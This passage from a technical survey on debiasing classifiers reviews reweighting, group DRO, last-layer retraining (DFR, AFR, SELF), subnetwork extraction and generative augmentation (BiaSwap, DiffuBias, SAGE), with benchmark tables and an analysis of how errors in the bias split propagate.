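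| Reweighting | Estimated | 88.6% / 79.6% | 82.7% / 77.2% | 88.3% / 80.5% |
| Gradient alignment | True | 89.1% / 88.6% | 87.9% / 87.7% | 92.3% / 91.8% |
| Gradient alignment | Estimated | 89.5% / 88.9% | 86.1% / 85.5% | 89.5% / 87.4% |

Plain reweighting loses seven to nine points by the end of training even with a perfect split, so the decline comes from the second step, not from errors in the first. Changing $\gamma$ did not stop the decline on Colored MNIST. Gradient alignment loses at most about two points. Its lead over reweighting at the best epoch is small, and its main advantage is that it doesn't require finding that epoch, which would take unbiased validation data.

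The method adds almost no computation, but it relies on the flagged examples really being conflicting. Zhao and colleagues therefore chose a threshold that favours precision over recall. They also use the same ratio for every class, because a batch rarely contains conflicting examples from all of them. The ratio does not correct for unequal class sizes, and the classes in their versions of Waterbirds and CelebA are equal in size.

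### Group DRO on pseudo-labels

Group DRO also changes its weights during training, and it can use groups estimated in the first step. Each cluster can serve as a group, or the flagged examples can divide each class into a flagged and an unflagged group. Training still minimizes the highest average loss of any group.

The losses determine the weights, so no upweight factor is needed. But every estimated group has to be worth protecting, because tiny or irrelevant clusters can mislead training, as with George. Strong regularisation or early stopping is as important as it is with true groups.

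With a good split, group DRO comes close to its results with true groups, as in the two-step version of Diffusing DeBias on Waterbirds. But SPARE's own sampling did better than group DRO on the same clusters, so group DRO is not always the best use of a split. Spread Spurious Attribute (2022) also runs group DRO on pseudo-labels, but it starts from a small set of true group labels, so it is only partly unsupervised.

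### Continuous weights from disagreement

A hard split treats an example just above the threshold very differently from one just below it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces DPR, which avoids this by giving each example its own sampling probability.

They start from group DRO with only two groups, aligned and conflicting. If the conflicting group has the higher average loss, the maximum equals that loss, which can be written as a sum over all $n$ training examples:

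$$\max(L_{\text{aligned}}, L_{\text{conflicting}}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(\text{conflicting} \mid x_i)}{P(\text{conflicting})}\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

With true labels, $P(\text{conflicting} \mid x_i)$ would be one or zero. Han and colleagues replace it with the probability that a biased model's prediction disagrees with the label, which is $1 - p_i$ if the biased model assigns probability $p_i$ to the labelled class. They then draw examples with probability

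$$r_i = \frac{1 - p_i}{\sum_j (1 - p_j)}.$$

The share of conflicting examples among the draws depends on how confident the biased model is. Suppose 5% of the examples are conflicting and the biased model assigns them $p = 0.1$, while it assigns the aligned examples $p = 0.95$. Conflicting examples then make up 49% of the draws. If the model assigns $p = 0.999$ to the aligned examples instead, that share rises to 98%, and the final model hardly trains on aligned examples. DPR therefore includes a temperature setting that makes the probabilities more or less extreme.

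The derivation also assumes that the model being trained does worse on conflicting examples. But Han and colleagues found that randomly initialised and ImageNet-pretrained networks have similar losses on aligned and conflicting examples, so they start the final model from the weights of the biased one. The sampling probabilities stay fixed afterwards, even if the final model eventually does better on conflicting examples than on aligned ones.

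On a version of bFFHQ with 0.5% conflicting faces, DPR reached 76.8% accuracy on conflicting test faces, compared with 70.6% for the best competing method, 56.1% for Just Train Twice and 55.9% for ordinary training. Han and colleagues then removed parts of DPR to see what each contributed.

| Start from the biased model | GCE for the biased model | Data augmentation | bFFHQ, conflicting faces | Colored MNIST, 99.5% aligned |
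|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 54.6% | 66.1% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 55.6% | 66.5% |
| Yes | No | No | 57.5% | 89.1% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 63.4% | 95.9% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 76.8% | 97.5% |

On bFFHQ, more than half of the gain comes from data augmentation. These random changes to colour and orientation add variety to the few conflicting faces, and without them DPR would be seven points below the best competitor. On Colored MNIST, the starting point matters far more. The benefit of the sampling probabilities is harder to isolate, because this experiment includes no run with a fixed upweight factor in their place. On CelebA, where Han and colleagues did not use this augmentation, DPR's worst-group accuracy was 88.9%, against 81.5% for Just Train Twice.

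### Contrastive training

*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) uses the split to decide which examples should have similar features. The first model is again an ordinary classifier, and its predictions determine the pairs used to train the second. Two examples form a positive pair if they share a class but received different predictions, and a negative pair if they have different classes but received the same prediction.

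For example, suppose the first model classified a waterbird on land as a landbird. Its positive partners are waterbirds that the model classified correctly, mostly on water. Its negative partners are landbirds that the model also classified as landbirds, mostly on land. Because the example shares its background mostly with the negative partners, the network has to use the bird to match it with the positive ones.

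In its usual form, the supervised contrastive loss for an example with normalised features $z$, positive partners $P$ and negative partners $N$ is

$$\ell_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \log \frac{e^{z \cdot z_p / \tau}}{\sum_{k \in P \cup N} e^{z \cdot z_k / \tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. The loss falls when $z$ moves towards its positive partners and away from its negative ones. A cross-entropy loss trains the classifier at the same time.

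The first model has to follow the bias closely enough for its predictions to stand in for the background. This requires a suitable regularisation penalty, since a model that has memorised the training set makes no errors and yields no pairs. Worst-group accuracy was 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, where group DRO with true groups reached 88.9%. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 68.9%, close to that of Just Train Twice, but average accuracy was much lower, at 81.7% compared with 91.1% for Just Train Twice.

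### Retraining only the last layer

All the methods so far train a full second network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether that is necessary. They trained ordinary networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on normal images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

| Training data | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, grey background |
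|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to class | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% aligned | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% aligned | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background was removed, the network that had never seen a conflicting image still recognised birds almost as well as one trained on birds alone. It had learned features for both the bird and the background, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's output was close to the sum of a part due to the bird and a part due to the background. The last layer determines how much each part counts, so retraining only that layer can be enough to correct the bias.

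These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have already given them good features for birds, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on two-part images. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the bias attribute. The bottom half showed the object to classify, which was a digit (7 or 9), an item of clothing (coat or dress) or a vehicle (car or truck). With 95% or 99% aligned images, a new last layer predicted the class almost as well as a network trained only on the bottom half. With 100% aligned images, the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of zero. Retraining the last layer still worked well for digits and clothing, but not for vehicles.

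Retraining only the last layer is therefore not enough when the bias matches the class in nearly all training examples and the class is much harder to recognise, because the network may never learn the class features. Useful features can also be lost before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) trains the new classifier on selected features from all layers to address this, and reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

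Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train an ordinary network and freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Take held-out examples with true group labels, keep all those from the smallest group, and draw equally many from each other group.
3. Train a new last layer on their features by logistic regression, with an $\ell_1$ penalty.
4. Repeat the draw ten times and average the results.

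On Waterbirds, half of the validation set serves as the held-out data, which leaves about 66 images per group. Held-out examples work considerably better than reused training examples, probably because the network has already fitted its training images, so their features make the correct class look easy to predict even where the network memorised the label.

DFR trains on true group labels, so it is not an unsupervised method. But it reduces the problem to finding a small, balanced set of held-out examples, and an estimated split can help select them.

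### Automatic feature reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replace the balanced set with a weighted one. Their method (AFR) trains an ordinary network to convergence on 80% of the training data, then retrains the last layer on the other 20%. Each of the $M$ held-out examples has the weight

$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}},$$

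where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first network assigns to the correct class, and $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$. The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights favour badly classified examples. The last layer's parameters $\phi$ then minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mu_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \phi) + \kappa \lVert \phi - \hat\phi \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat\phi$ are their original values and $\kappa$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from them.

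With $\gamma = 4.4$, an example at $\hat p = 0.1$ counts about 50 times as much as one of the same class at $\hat p = 0.99$. On Waterbirds, this setting gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight. Worst-group accuracy stayed well above that of ordinary training for every $\gamma$ from 0 to 30, so the improvement does not depend on this exact value. Even $\gamma = 0$ helped, because it still balances the classes.

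AFR avoids the memorisation problem of the first step. The network can memorise the 80% it trains on, but it still does badly on held-out conflicting examples. The first run therefore needs no early stopping or special loss. However, the split leaves less data for learning the features and very few conflicting examples for retraining the last layer. On Waterbirds, a fifth of the training data contains only about 11 waterbirds on land, which is one reason AFR penalises moving far from $\hat\phi$.

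Qiu and colleagues list these worst-group accuracies, partly from earlier papers, and measured the extra training time relative to ordinary training.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 205% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5% | 88.8% | – | 68.9% | 550% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% | 6% |
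| DFR, with true groups | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% | – |

AFR at least roughly matches Just Train Twice on all four datasets with a small fraction of the computation. Just Train Twice has two training runs but takes three times as long as ordinary training because its heavily regularised first model converges slowly and the repeated examples lengthen the second run.

AFR gets good results except on CelebA, and Qiu and colleagues traced the cause. Blond men have the lowest accuracy, but blond women have the second lowest and outnumber them about 16 to 1. A small $\gamma$ gives blond men too little weight, while a large one gives blond women so much that accuracy on the other groups drops. With true group-balanced weights, the same last layer reached 86%. Qiu and colleagues then trained a small network to find the best possible weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels,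 but even those weights could not balance the groups. The limit therefore applies to any reweighting method that uses only this information, including Just Train Twice. Correct-N-Contrast does much better on CelebA, possibly because it does not depend on balanced weights.

### Selection by disagreement

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, first tested how much of DFR's gain comes from balancing the groups. They retrained the last layer on held-out data balanced only by class. Averaged over four datasets, this reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without class balancing.

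Their own method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), picks a small set of held-out examples that should contain a higher proportion of the worst group. Its best version picks examples on which the fully trained network and an early-stopped copy disagree. The two networks rely on the bias and on the class features to different degrees, so they are most likely to disagree where the bias points to the wrong class. These examples are too few to train a new last layer from scratch, so SELF fine-tunes the existing one. Only the selected examples need class labels, and they make up less than 3% of the held-out set, sometimes as few as 20 examples.

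| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments, four groups | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ordinary training | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Class-balanced last layer | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR, with true groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

SELF comes close to DFR on every dataset, and its largest lead over class balancing is on CelebA, where the groups within a class are very unequal. The Waterbirds results are less informative because the held-out data come from the validation set, which has balanced backgrounds, so any method that trains on them benefits. Half of that set contains more waterbirds on land than the entire training set. The CivilComments figures are not comparable with those in the AFR table, because LaBonte and colleagues merged the identity groups into one.

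Just Train Twice needs an early-stopped model that does badly on the worst group. SELF also works when the early-stopped model has high worst-group accuracy that falls with further training, as happens on CivilComments.

### Searching for an unbiased subnetwork

De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, keep every weight of the trained network fixed and look for parts to remove. Their method is called Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE). It attaches a number $m_i$ to each neuron or filter, keeps those with $m_i \ge 0$ and switches off the rest. Training changes only these numbers, to minimise

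$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j\, \ell(x_j, y_j) + \gamma\, I(\hat b, b).$$

The first term is a reweighted loss. The second penalises bias information in the features by measuring how much information an extra classifier's guess $\hat b$ contains about the bias attribute $b$. With ten classes and a share $\rho$ of aligned examples, the weight $r_j$ is $1/(10\rho)$ for aligned examples and $9/(10(1 - \rho))$ for conflicting ones. At $\rho = 0.997$, a conflicting example counts about 3,000 times as much as an aligned one.

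In the unsupervised version, an identification model trains for one epoch, and its predicted class is the pseudo-label for $b$. De Moura Matos and colleagues tested this on Biased MNIST, where the bias attribute is the background colour. With 99.7% aligned images, accuracy on unbiased test data rose from 66.1% to 90.4%, or to 90.0% without an unbiased validation set to choose among subnetworks. With true bias labels, it reached 90.8%. The pseudo-labels worked nearly as well as true labels because the identification model's predictions closely followed the colour after one epoch. Predictions are unlikely to follow a subtler bias so closely. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 87.5%, but this is an average over the three best runs.

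In an experiment with true labels and 99% aligned images, most of the gain came from reweighting. Accuracy was 91.9% with neither the weights nor the penalty, 96.0% with the weights alone and 91.1% with the penalty alone. Such extreme example weights may work because the method trains only 240 switches in a network with 531,210 network weights, so it has little capacity to memorise the conflicting images.

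Like DFR, BISE can only use what the original network has learned. When 99.9% of the training images followed the bias, the original network did no better than chance (10.0%), and the subnetwork reached only 15.7% accuracy even with true bias labels. Fine-tuning the subnetwork's weights on the same biased data with the reweighted loss raised this to 60.5%.

### Matching the second step to the split

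| What the first step provides | Suitable second step | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A precise list of conflicting examples | Gradient alignment | Classes of similar size, or a separate correction for class size |
| A rough list with many false alarms | A moderate upweight factor, by repetition or resampling | Early stopping or strong regularisation |
| Several clusters per class | Sampling by cluster size, or group DRO | For group DRO, no tiny or meaningless clusters |
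| A score for every example, with no clear threshold | DPR | A biased model whose confidence is neither too high nor too low |
| Predictions that follow the bias, in data where weights cannot balance the groups | Correct-N-Contrast | Several times the usual training time |
| An ordinary trained network and some held-out data | AFR, or SELF if few held-out examples have class labels | Class features already present in the network |
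| Reliable pseudo-labels for the bias attribute itself | Group DRO, or BISE if the final network should also be smaller | For BISE, class features already present in the network |

When little is known about the split, AFR is a reasonable first method to try, because it needs no specially trained identification model and takes little longer than ordinary training. If AFR barely improves accuracy on conflicting examples, the network may lack the class features, and retraining the whole network is then the better option.

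## BiaSwap and the generation of bias-conflicting images

Reweighting and resampling can only use the conflicting images that the training set already contains. BiaSwap creates new ones. It takes an aligned image and gives it the bias attribute of a conflicting image, so that a photograph of a young woman turns into one of a young man. More recent methods do something similar with diffusion models. (Diffusing DeBias also generates images, but they are aligned ones for training an identification model.)

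### Variety and repetition

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, separated the effect of repeating bias-conflicting images from the effect of having more distinct ones. They drew these images from a dataset that was either 1% or 5% bias-conflicting, and put either 2 or 128 of them in each batch of 256. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test images.

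| Conflicting images in the dataset | Conflicting images per batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 49.9% | 24.0% |
| 1% | 128 | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| 5% | 2 | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| 5% | 128 | 83.8% | 47.0% |

Repeating the conflicting images helped in every case, but drawing them from a larger pool helped more. Two conflicting images per batch from the larger pool gave better results than 128 from the smaller one. The 78.0% on Colored MNIST has a standard deviation of six points over three runs, but the larger pool also did better on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the runs varied by less than one point. Lee and colleagues explain that a small pool may contain no scribbled or slanted examples of a digit, and that a network memorises the few shapes it sees repeatedly.

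Emphasising a few images can also lower accuracy on the aligned ones. When Kim and colleagues ran Learning from Failure on bFFHQ, it classified 59.9% of the aligned test faces correctly, compared with 98.6% for ordinary training. They suspect that repeatedly emphasising a few conflicting faces makes the network underfit all the others, but they did not test this.

### The bias score

BiaSwap starts with a biased classifier, trained with generalised cross-entropy ($q = 0.7$) so that it favours easy examples. If this classifier assigns probability $p_k$ to class $k$ and predicts $\hat y$ for an image with label $y$, the image's bias score is

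$$s(x) = \left|\, \mathbb{1}[\hat y = y] - \max_k p_k \,\right|,$$

where the first term is one for a correct prediction and zero for a wrong one. Here are the scores of three invented faces, all labelled "young".

| Face | Prediction | Highest probability | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young woman | Young (correct) | 0.98 | 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 |
| First young man | Old (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0 = 0.95 |
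| Second young man | Young (correct) | 0.60 | 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 |

With two classes, the score is one minus the probability of the correct class. With ten classes, it can be much lower than that. If the classifier mislabels a digit and its highest probability is only 0.3, the digit scores 0.3 and ranks as less conflicting than the second young man.

An image counts as conflicting if its score is above the mean score of the training set. This rule needs no tuning, and its threshold adapts to the classifier's confidence. The mean was 0.036 on Colored MNIST, 0.090 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.023 on BAR and 0.008 on bFFHQ. With a threshold of 0.008, a face counts as aligned only if the classifier gives its correct age a probability of at least 0.992, so all three invented faces count as conflicting, including the young woman. The rule also flags images even when none conflict with the bias. On BAR,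 for instance, it flagged some black-and-white photographs of divers.

### Swapping the bias attribute

BiaSwap generates images with a swapping autoencoder, an image-translation network that Park and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its encoder $E$ turns an image into a content code $z_c$, which mostly captures layout and shape, and a style code $z_s$, which captures appearance. Its generator $G$ turns a pair of codes back into an image. BiaSwap makes a swapped image $G(z_c^1, z_s^2)$ from the content code of an aligned image $x^1$ and the style code of a conflicting image $x^2$.

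Training combines four losses with equal weight. The first is the reconstruction error $\lVert x - G(E(x)) \rVert^2$, which keeps the codes from losing information. Two more come from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images from generated ones, and they push both the reconstructions and the swapped images to look real. The fourth makes the style transfer work. A second discriminator compares small patches of the swapped image with patches of $x^2$, and the generator has to make them look as if they came from the same image:

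$$\ell_{\text{patch}} = -\log D_{\text{patch}}\big(\text{patch of } G(z_c^1, z_s^2),\ \text{patches of } x^2\big).$$

The original autoencoder picks these patches at random and so transfers the overall style. Kim and colleagues want to transfer mainly the bias attribute, so they pick patches where the biased classifier finds its evidence. A class activation map shows where that is. If $f_k(u, v)$ is the output of the classifier's $k$-th filter at position $(u, v)$ and $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects this filter to class $c$, the map and the sampling probability are

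$$I_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(u,v), \qquad P(u,v) = \frac{e^{I_c(u,v)/\tau}}{\sum_{u',v'} e^{I_c(u',v')/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau = 10$ keeps the sampler from repeatedly choosing the same position. If the map is 20 at one position and 0 at another, the sampler is about seven times as likely to choose the first, compared with almost 500 million times without the temperature.

On Colored MNIST, the maps follow the coloured strokes. On bFFHQ, they highlight the face, which shows both age and gender, so their location alone cannot distinguish the bias attribute from the class. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that perfect translation is difficult when the bias is complex or there are few training images.

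The final classifier trains from scratch on the real and swapped images, with ordinary cross-entropy and no example weights. The swapped images add many more young men, with the varied poses, expressions and accessories of the young women. The bias attribute still varies only as much as it does in the few real conflicting images.

### Accuracy on aligned and conflicting images

Kim and colleagues tested each model on aligned images and on a second set, which was unbiased for Colored MNIST and contained only conflicting images for bFFHQ and BAR.

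| Dataset (aligned training images) | Aligned: ordinary training | Aligned: Learning from Failure | Aligned: BiaSwap | Second set: ordinary training | Second set: Learning from Failure | Second set: BiaSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (95%) | 99.2% | 80.3% | 98.0% | 79.5% | 84.7% | 90.9% |
| Colored MNIST (98%) | 99.8% | 69.1% | 98.3% | 62.6% | 75.9% | 85.3% |
| Colored MNIST (99%) | 99.7% | 62.3% | 98.5% | 48.8% | 70.1% | 83.7% |
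| Colored MNIST (99.5%) | 99.4% | 72.9% | 98.5% | 32.7% | 61.6% | 85.8% |
| bFFHQ (99%) | 98.6% | 59.9% | 99.1% | 51.0% | 55.6% | 58.9% |
| BAR (100%) | 95.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% | 49.6% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

BiaSwap keeps almost all of the accuracy on aligned images. On Colored MNIST it also holds up well as the bias gets stronger, while Learning from Failure loses 23 points as the bias ratio rises from 95% to 99.5%. Recolouring a digit is an easy image translation, which probably explains much of this success.

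The gains on photographs are much smaller. On bFFHQ, BiaSwap gets 41% of the conflicting faces wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. The comparison with Learning from Failure on this dataset is doubtful, because that method did little better than guessing even on aligned faces. In the BiasEnsemble experiments, with the same share of conflicting faces in training, Learning from Failure scored ten points higher on conflicting faces than BiaSwap did in Kim and colleagues' experiments. On BAR, the two methods are 0.3 points apart, and Kim and colleagues don't report the variation between runs.

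They also tried a generic augmentation, which repaints the training images in the style of unrelated pictures. Unbiased accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.8% on Colored MNIST and from 74.9% to 69.9% on bFFHQ, while BiaSwap reached 83.7% and 79.0%. Adding variety unrelated to the bias can therefore lower accuracy, although the repainted images also looked much less realistic.

### How good the split is

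For bFFHQ, Kim and colleagues report a precision of 65.5% and a recall of 70.6%. With 99% aligned images, precision and recall are 97.5% and 92.1% on Colored MNIST, and 60.7% and 87.3% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Each figure is the average of the values for conflicting and aligned images. According to the paper's appendix, Kim and colleagues measured them on the unbiased test set, where conflicting images are common, so they do not give the precision of the split on the rare conflicting images in the training set.

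The bFFHQ figures fit a test set with 1% conflicting faces, like the training set, but not an unbiased one. When aligned and conflicting faces are equally common, any split better than chance has an averaged precision at least as high as its averaged recall, but here the precision is five points lower. With 1% conflicting faces, the figures imply a precision of about 32% and a recall of about 42% for those faces. These values also reproduce the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 67.7% that Kim and colleagues list.

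If the measurements come from the training set, BiaSwap flagged about 81 of the 192 conflicting faces and about 175 aligned ones. The biased classifier must then have given the correct age a probability of at least 0.992 for each of the other 111 conflicting faces, so it would have memorised more than half of the conflicting faces. This is only a reconstruction from three averages, but it agrees with the other evidence that generalised cross-entropy delays memorisation without preventing it.

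### What the split and the activation map contribute

Kim and colleagues removed each component in turn.

| Version | Colored MNIST, aligned | Colored MNIST, unbiased | bFFHQ, aligned | bFFHQ, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the split | 99.9% | 43.0% | 99.2% | 45.0% |
| Without the activation map | 99.0% | 84.2% | 99.0% | 51.2% |
| Full BiaSwap | 99.2% | 86.0% | 99.1% | 58.9% |

The 86.0% doesn't match any of the four Colored MNIST results in the main comparison, so it's safest to compare it only with the other rows here.

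Without the split, BiaSwap pairs images at random, so if 99% of the images in a class are aligned, 98% of the swaps join two aligned images. A swap between the faces of two young women, for example, produces the face of another young woman. Only 1% of the swaps take their style from a conflicting image, so the enlarged training set is as biased as the original. Even with a mediocre split, where a third of the flagged faces truly conflict with the bias, about a third of the swaps use a conflicting style.

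The activation map adds only 1.9 points on Colored MNIST, where colour is almost the only thing to transfer. On bFFHQ, BiaSwap without the map does no better than ordinary training, so its gain on bias-conflicting faces depends entirely on choosing the right patches.

### Swapping features instead of images

Combining two bias-aligned images from different classes can produce a bias-conflicting one. For example, if most 0s are red and most 1s are blue, giving a 0 the colour of a typical 1 produces a blue 0. Lee and colleagues, including all three BiaSwap authors, built a method on this idea that generates no images.

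Their network has two encoders. One learns the bias attribute with generalised cross-entropy, and the other learns the class with the example weights of Learning from Failure. After 10,000 updates, the method starts to shuffle the bias features within each batch, pairing the class features of one image with the bias features of another. The classifier trains on both the mixed and the original features.

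On Colored MNIST with 99% aligned digits, the method with delayed shuffling reached 81.7% on unbiased test images, compared with 61.9% for Learning from Failure and 52.1% for ordinary training. Accuracy was 74.0% without any shuffling. It fell to 72.3% when shuffling began at the first update, because the two encoders had not yet separated digit from colour. On a version of bFFHQ with only 0.5% conflicting faces, the method reached 63.9% on conflicting faces, 1.7 points above Learning from Failure.

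### Generating images from captions

Training an image generator from scratch takes a long time, and pretrained diffusion models avoid most of this cost. DiffuBias, which Ko, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models*, describes conflicting images in words and generates new ones from the descriptions:

1. Train a biased classifier with generalised cross-entropy and take the 100 training images with the highest loss.
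2. Let a captioning model write three captions for each image, such as "the man is climbing up the side of an ice wall".
3. Discard captions that contain none of the most frequent words, which usually include the class names.
4. Generate images from the remaining captions with a pretrained diffusion model, and train the final classifier on real and generated images.

Ko and colleagues' method, DiffuBias, took about 3 hours to generate images for bFFHQ, compared with more than 10 and 35 hours for two methods that train their own generators. With 1% conflicting training images, its accuracy was 79.5% on bFFHQ and 74.4% on a version of BAR, while Learning from Failure reached 69.9% on both. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, DiffuBias did worse than Learning from Failure (30.8% against 33.6%) because the captions rarely mention fog or pixelation, and the method can't address a bias that is missing from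 the captions.

Errors in the first step also produce bad images. Some generated faces had the wrong age for their label or showed an ordinary old man in a suit, and Ko and colleagues suspect that aligned images were among the top 100. With 0.5% conflicting faces, some of the top 100 must be aligned, because bFFHQ then contains only 96 conflicting faces.

Pretrained image generators are also biased. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, often generates water backgrounds when prompted for a waterbird on land. They fine-tune it separately on each group's images to address this, which requires group labels. In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that images from earlier generation methods are often unrealistic and keep much of the bias.

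### SAGE: clusters in place of group labels

*SAGE*, a preprint from September 2026, also fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on the training images, but replaces the group labels with clusters. It computes image features with CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, and clusters each class separately with an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically. It then assigns each cluster an artificial word and trains the diffusion model with prompts of the form "a photo of [class name] [cluster word]", so that the word comes to represent whatever the cluster's images share.

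SAGE next generates as many images as the training set contains, most of them for rare clusters. Clusters whose words have become very similar first merge into a group $G$. With $|G|$ clusters and $N(G)$ training images in the group, each of its clusters has the sampling probability

$$P(k) = \frac{1}{|G|} \cdot \frac{1/N(G)}{\sum_{G'} 1/N(G')}.$$

A group of 25 images therefore gets 20 times as many generated images as a group of 500. Merging matters because the clustering algorithm may split 500 similar images into 20 clusters of 25, each of which would otherwise get as many new images as a truly rare cluster. On Waterbirds, two clusters of 25 images each showed birds on the unusual background.

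SAGE then trains an ordinary classifier on the real and generated images. Finally, it generates a small set with the same number of images for each merged group and retrains the classifier's last layer on that set, as in deep feature reweighting.

The clusters matched the bias attribute well on CelebA, where 98.2% of the faces shared the majority gender of their cluster. Treating each class as one cluster would give only 58%. On Waterbirds, the corresponding figures are 93.7% and 86%, a much smaller improvement.

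The table shows worst-group accuracy for each part of the method. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog images. In the training images, cats appear with beds and sofas, and dogs appear with benches and bikes. The test images all show shelves instead.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| With generic Stable Diffusion images added | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
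| With SAGE's images added | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary training, last layer retrained on generated images (best size) | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Full SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Adding thousands of targeted images to the training set raises worst-group accuracy by only four to six points. On Waterbirds and CelebA, retraining the last layer on about 500 generated images produces more than 90% of the full gain, which fits the results of Kirichenko and colleagues on last-layer retraining. Generated images seem to be more useful here as a balanced set for retraining the last layer than as extra training data. The added training images account for a large part of the improvement only on MetaShift.

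*SAGE* also compares generated sets with real balanced validation sets. On CelebA, the generated set scored 20 points higher, but the real set reached only 62.8%, below the roughly 88% that deep feature reweighting normally reaches. The experiment used a single draw of images and no $\ell_1$ penalty, so it doesn't show that generated images are better than real ones.

SAGE uses class labels but no group labels in training or validation, and it uses the true bias labels only afterwards, to check the clusters. It depends on two large pretrained models, and some of its settings are hard to explain. The merging threshold differs between datasets, and the classifier's settings come from the group DRO experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. Worst-group accuracy also varies with the size of the generated balanced set. On Waterbirds, after retraining the last layer, it was 84.1% with 8 images per cluster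 word, 88.6% with 12 and 85.9% with 16. *SAGE* does not explain how to choose among these values without group labels.

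## How errors in the split reach the final model

Errors in the split carry over to the second step, whichever method it uses. A false alarm is an aligned example that the split flags as conflicting, and a missed example is a conflicting one that it leaves unflagged. The harm from each kind of error depends on how the second step assigns weights.

### Measuring a split

Accuracy, the share of training examples that the split labels correctly, can be high even when the split finds no conflicting examples. In the version of bFFHQ that Ciranni and colleagues use, 99.5% of the faces are aligned, so a split that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99.5%. On Waterbirds, it would have an accuracy of 95.0%. Ciranni and colleagues count every image that their biased classifier gets wrong as conflicting, and they report lower accuracies of 96% on bFFHQ and 89% on Waterbirds, which they describe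 as very high.

If these figures are plain accuracies, they also limit precision. An accuracy of 96% means 768 errors among 19,200 faces. If the classifier found all 96 conflicting faces, all 768 errors would be false alarms, and only 96 of the 864 flagged faces (11%) would conflict with the bias. If it missed some, precision would be even lower. The same calculation gives at most 31% for Waterbirds.

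Let $\pi$ be the share of conflicting examples in the training data, $r$ the recall, and $f$ the false-positive rate, which is the share of aligned examples that the split flags. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi r + (1-\pi)(1-f), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With $\pi = 0.005$, raising recall from 0% to 100% adds only half a percentage point to accuracy, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate.

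The table compares three splits of the Waterbirds training set. The first flags no examples, the second is the error set of Just Train Twice, and the third comes from *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026), whose method is explained below. Apart from Kumar's precision and recall, the figures are calculated from the group counts.

| Split | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
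|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing flagged | 95.0% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Just Train Twice | 94.5% | 46% | 49% | 3.1% |
| Kumar | 92.4% | 36.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |

The useless split is the most accurate of the three. The other two raised worst-group accuracy by 14 and 23.5 points over ordinary training in their respective experiments.

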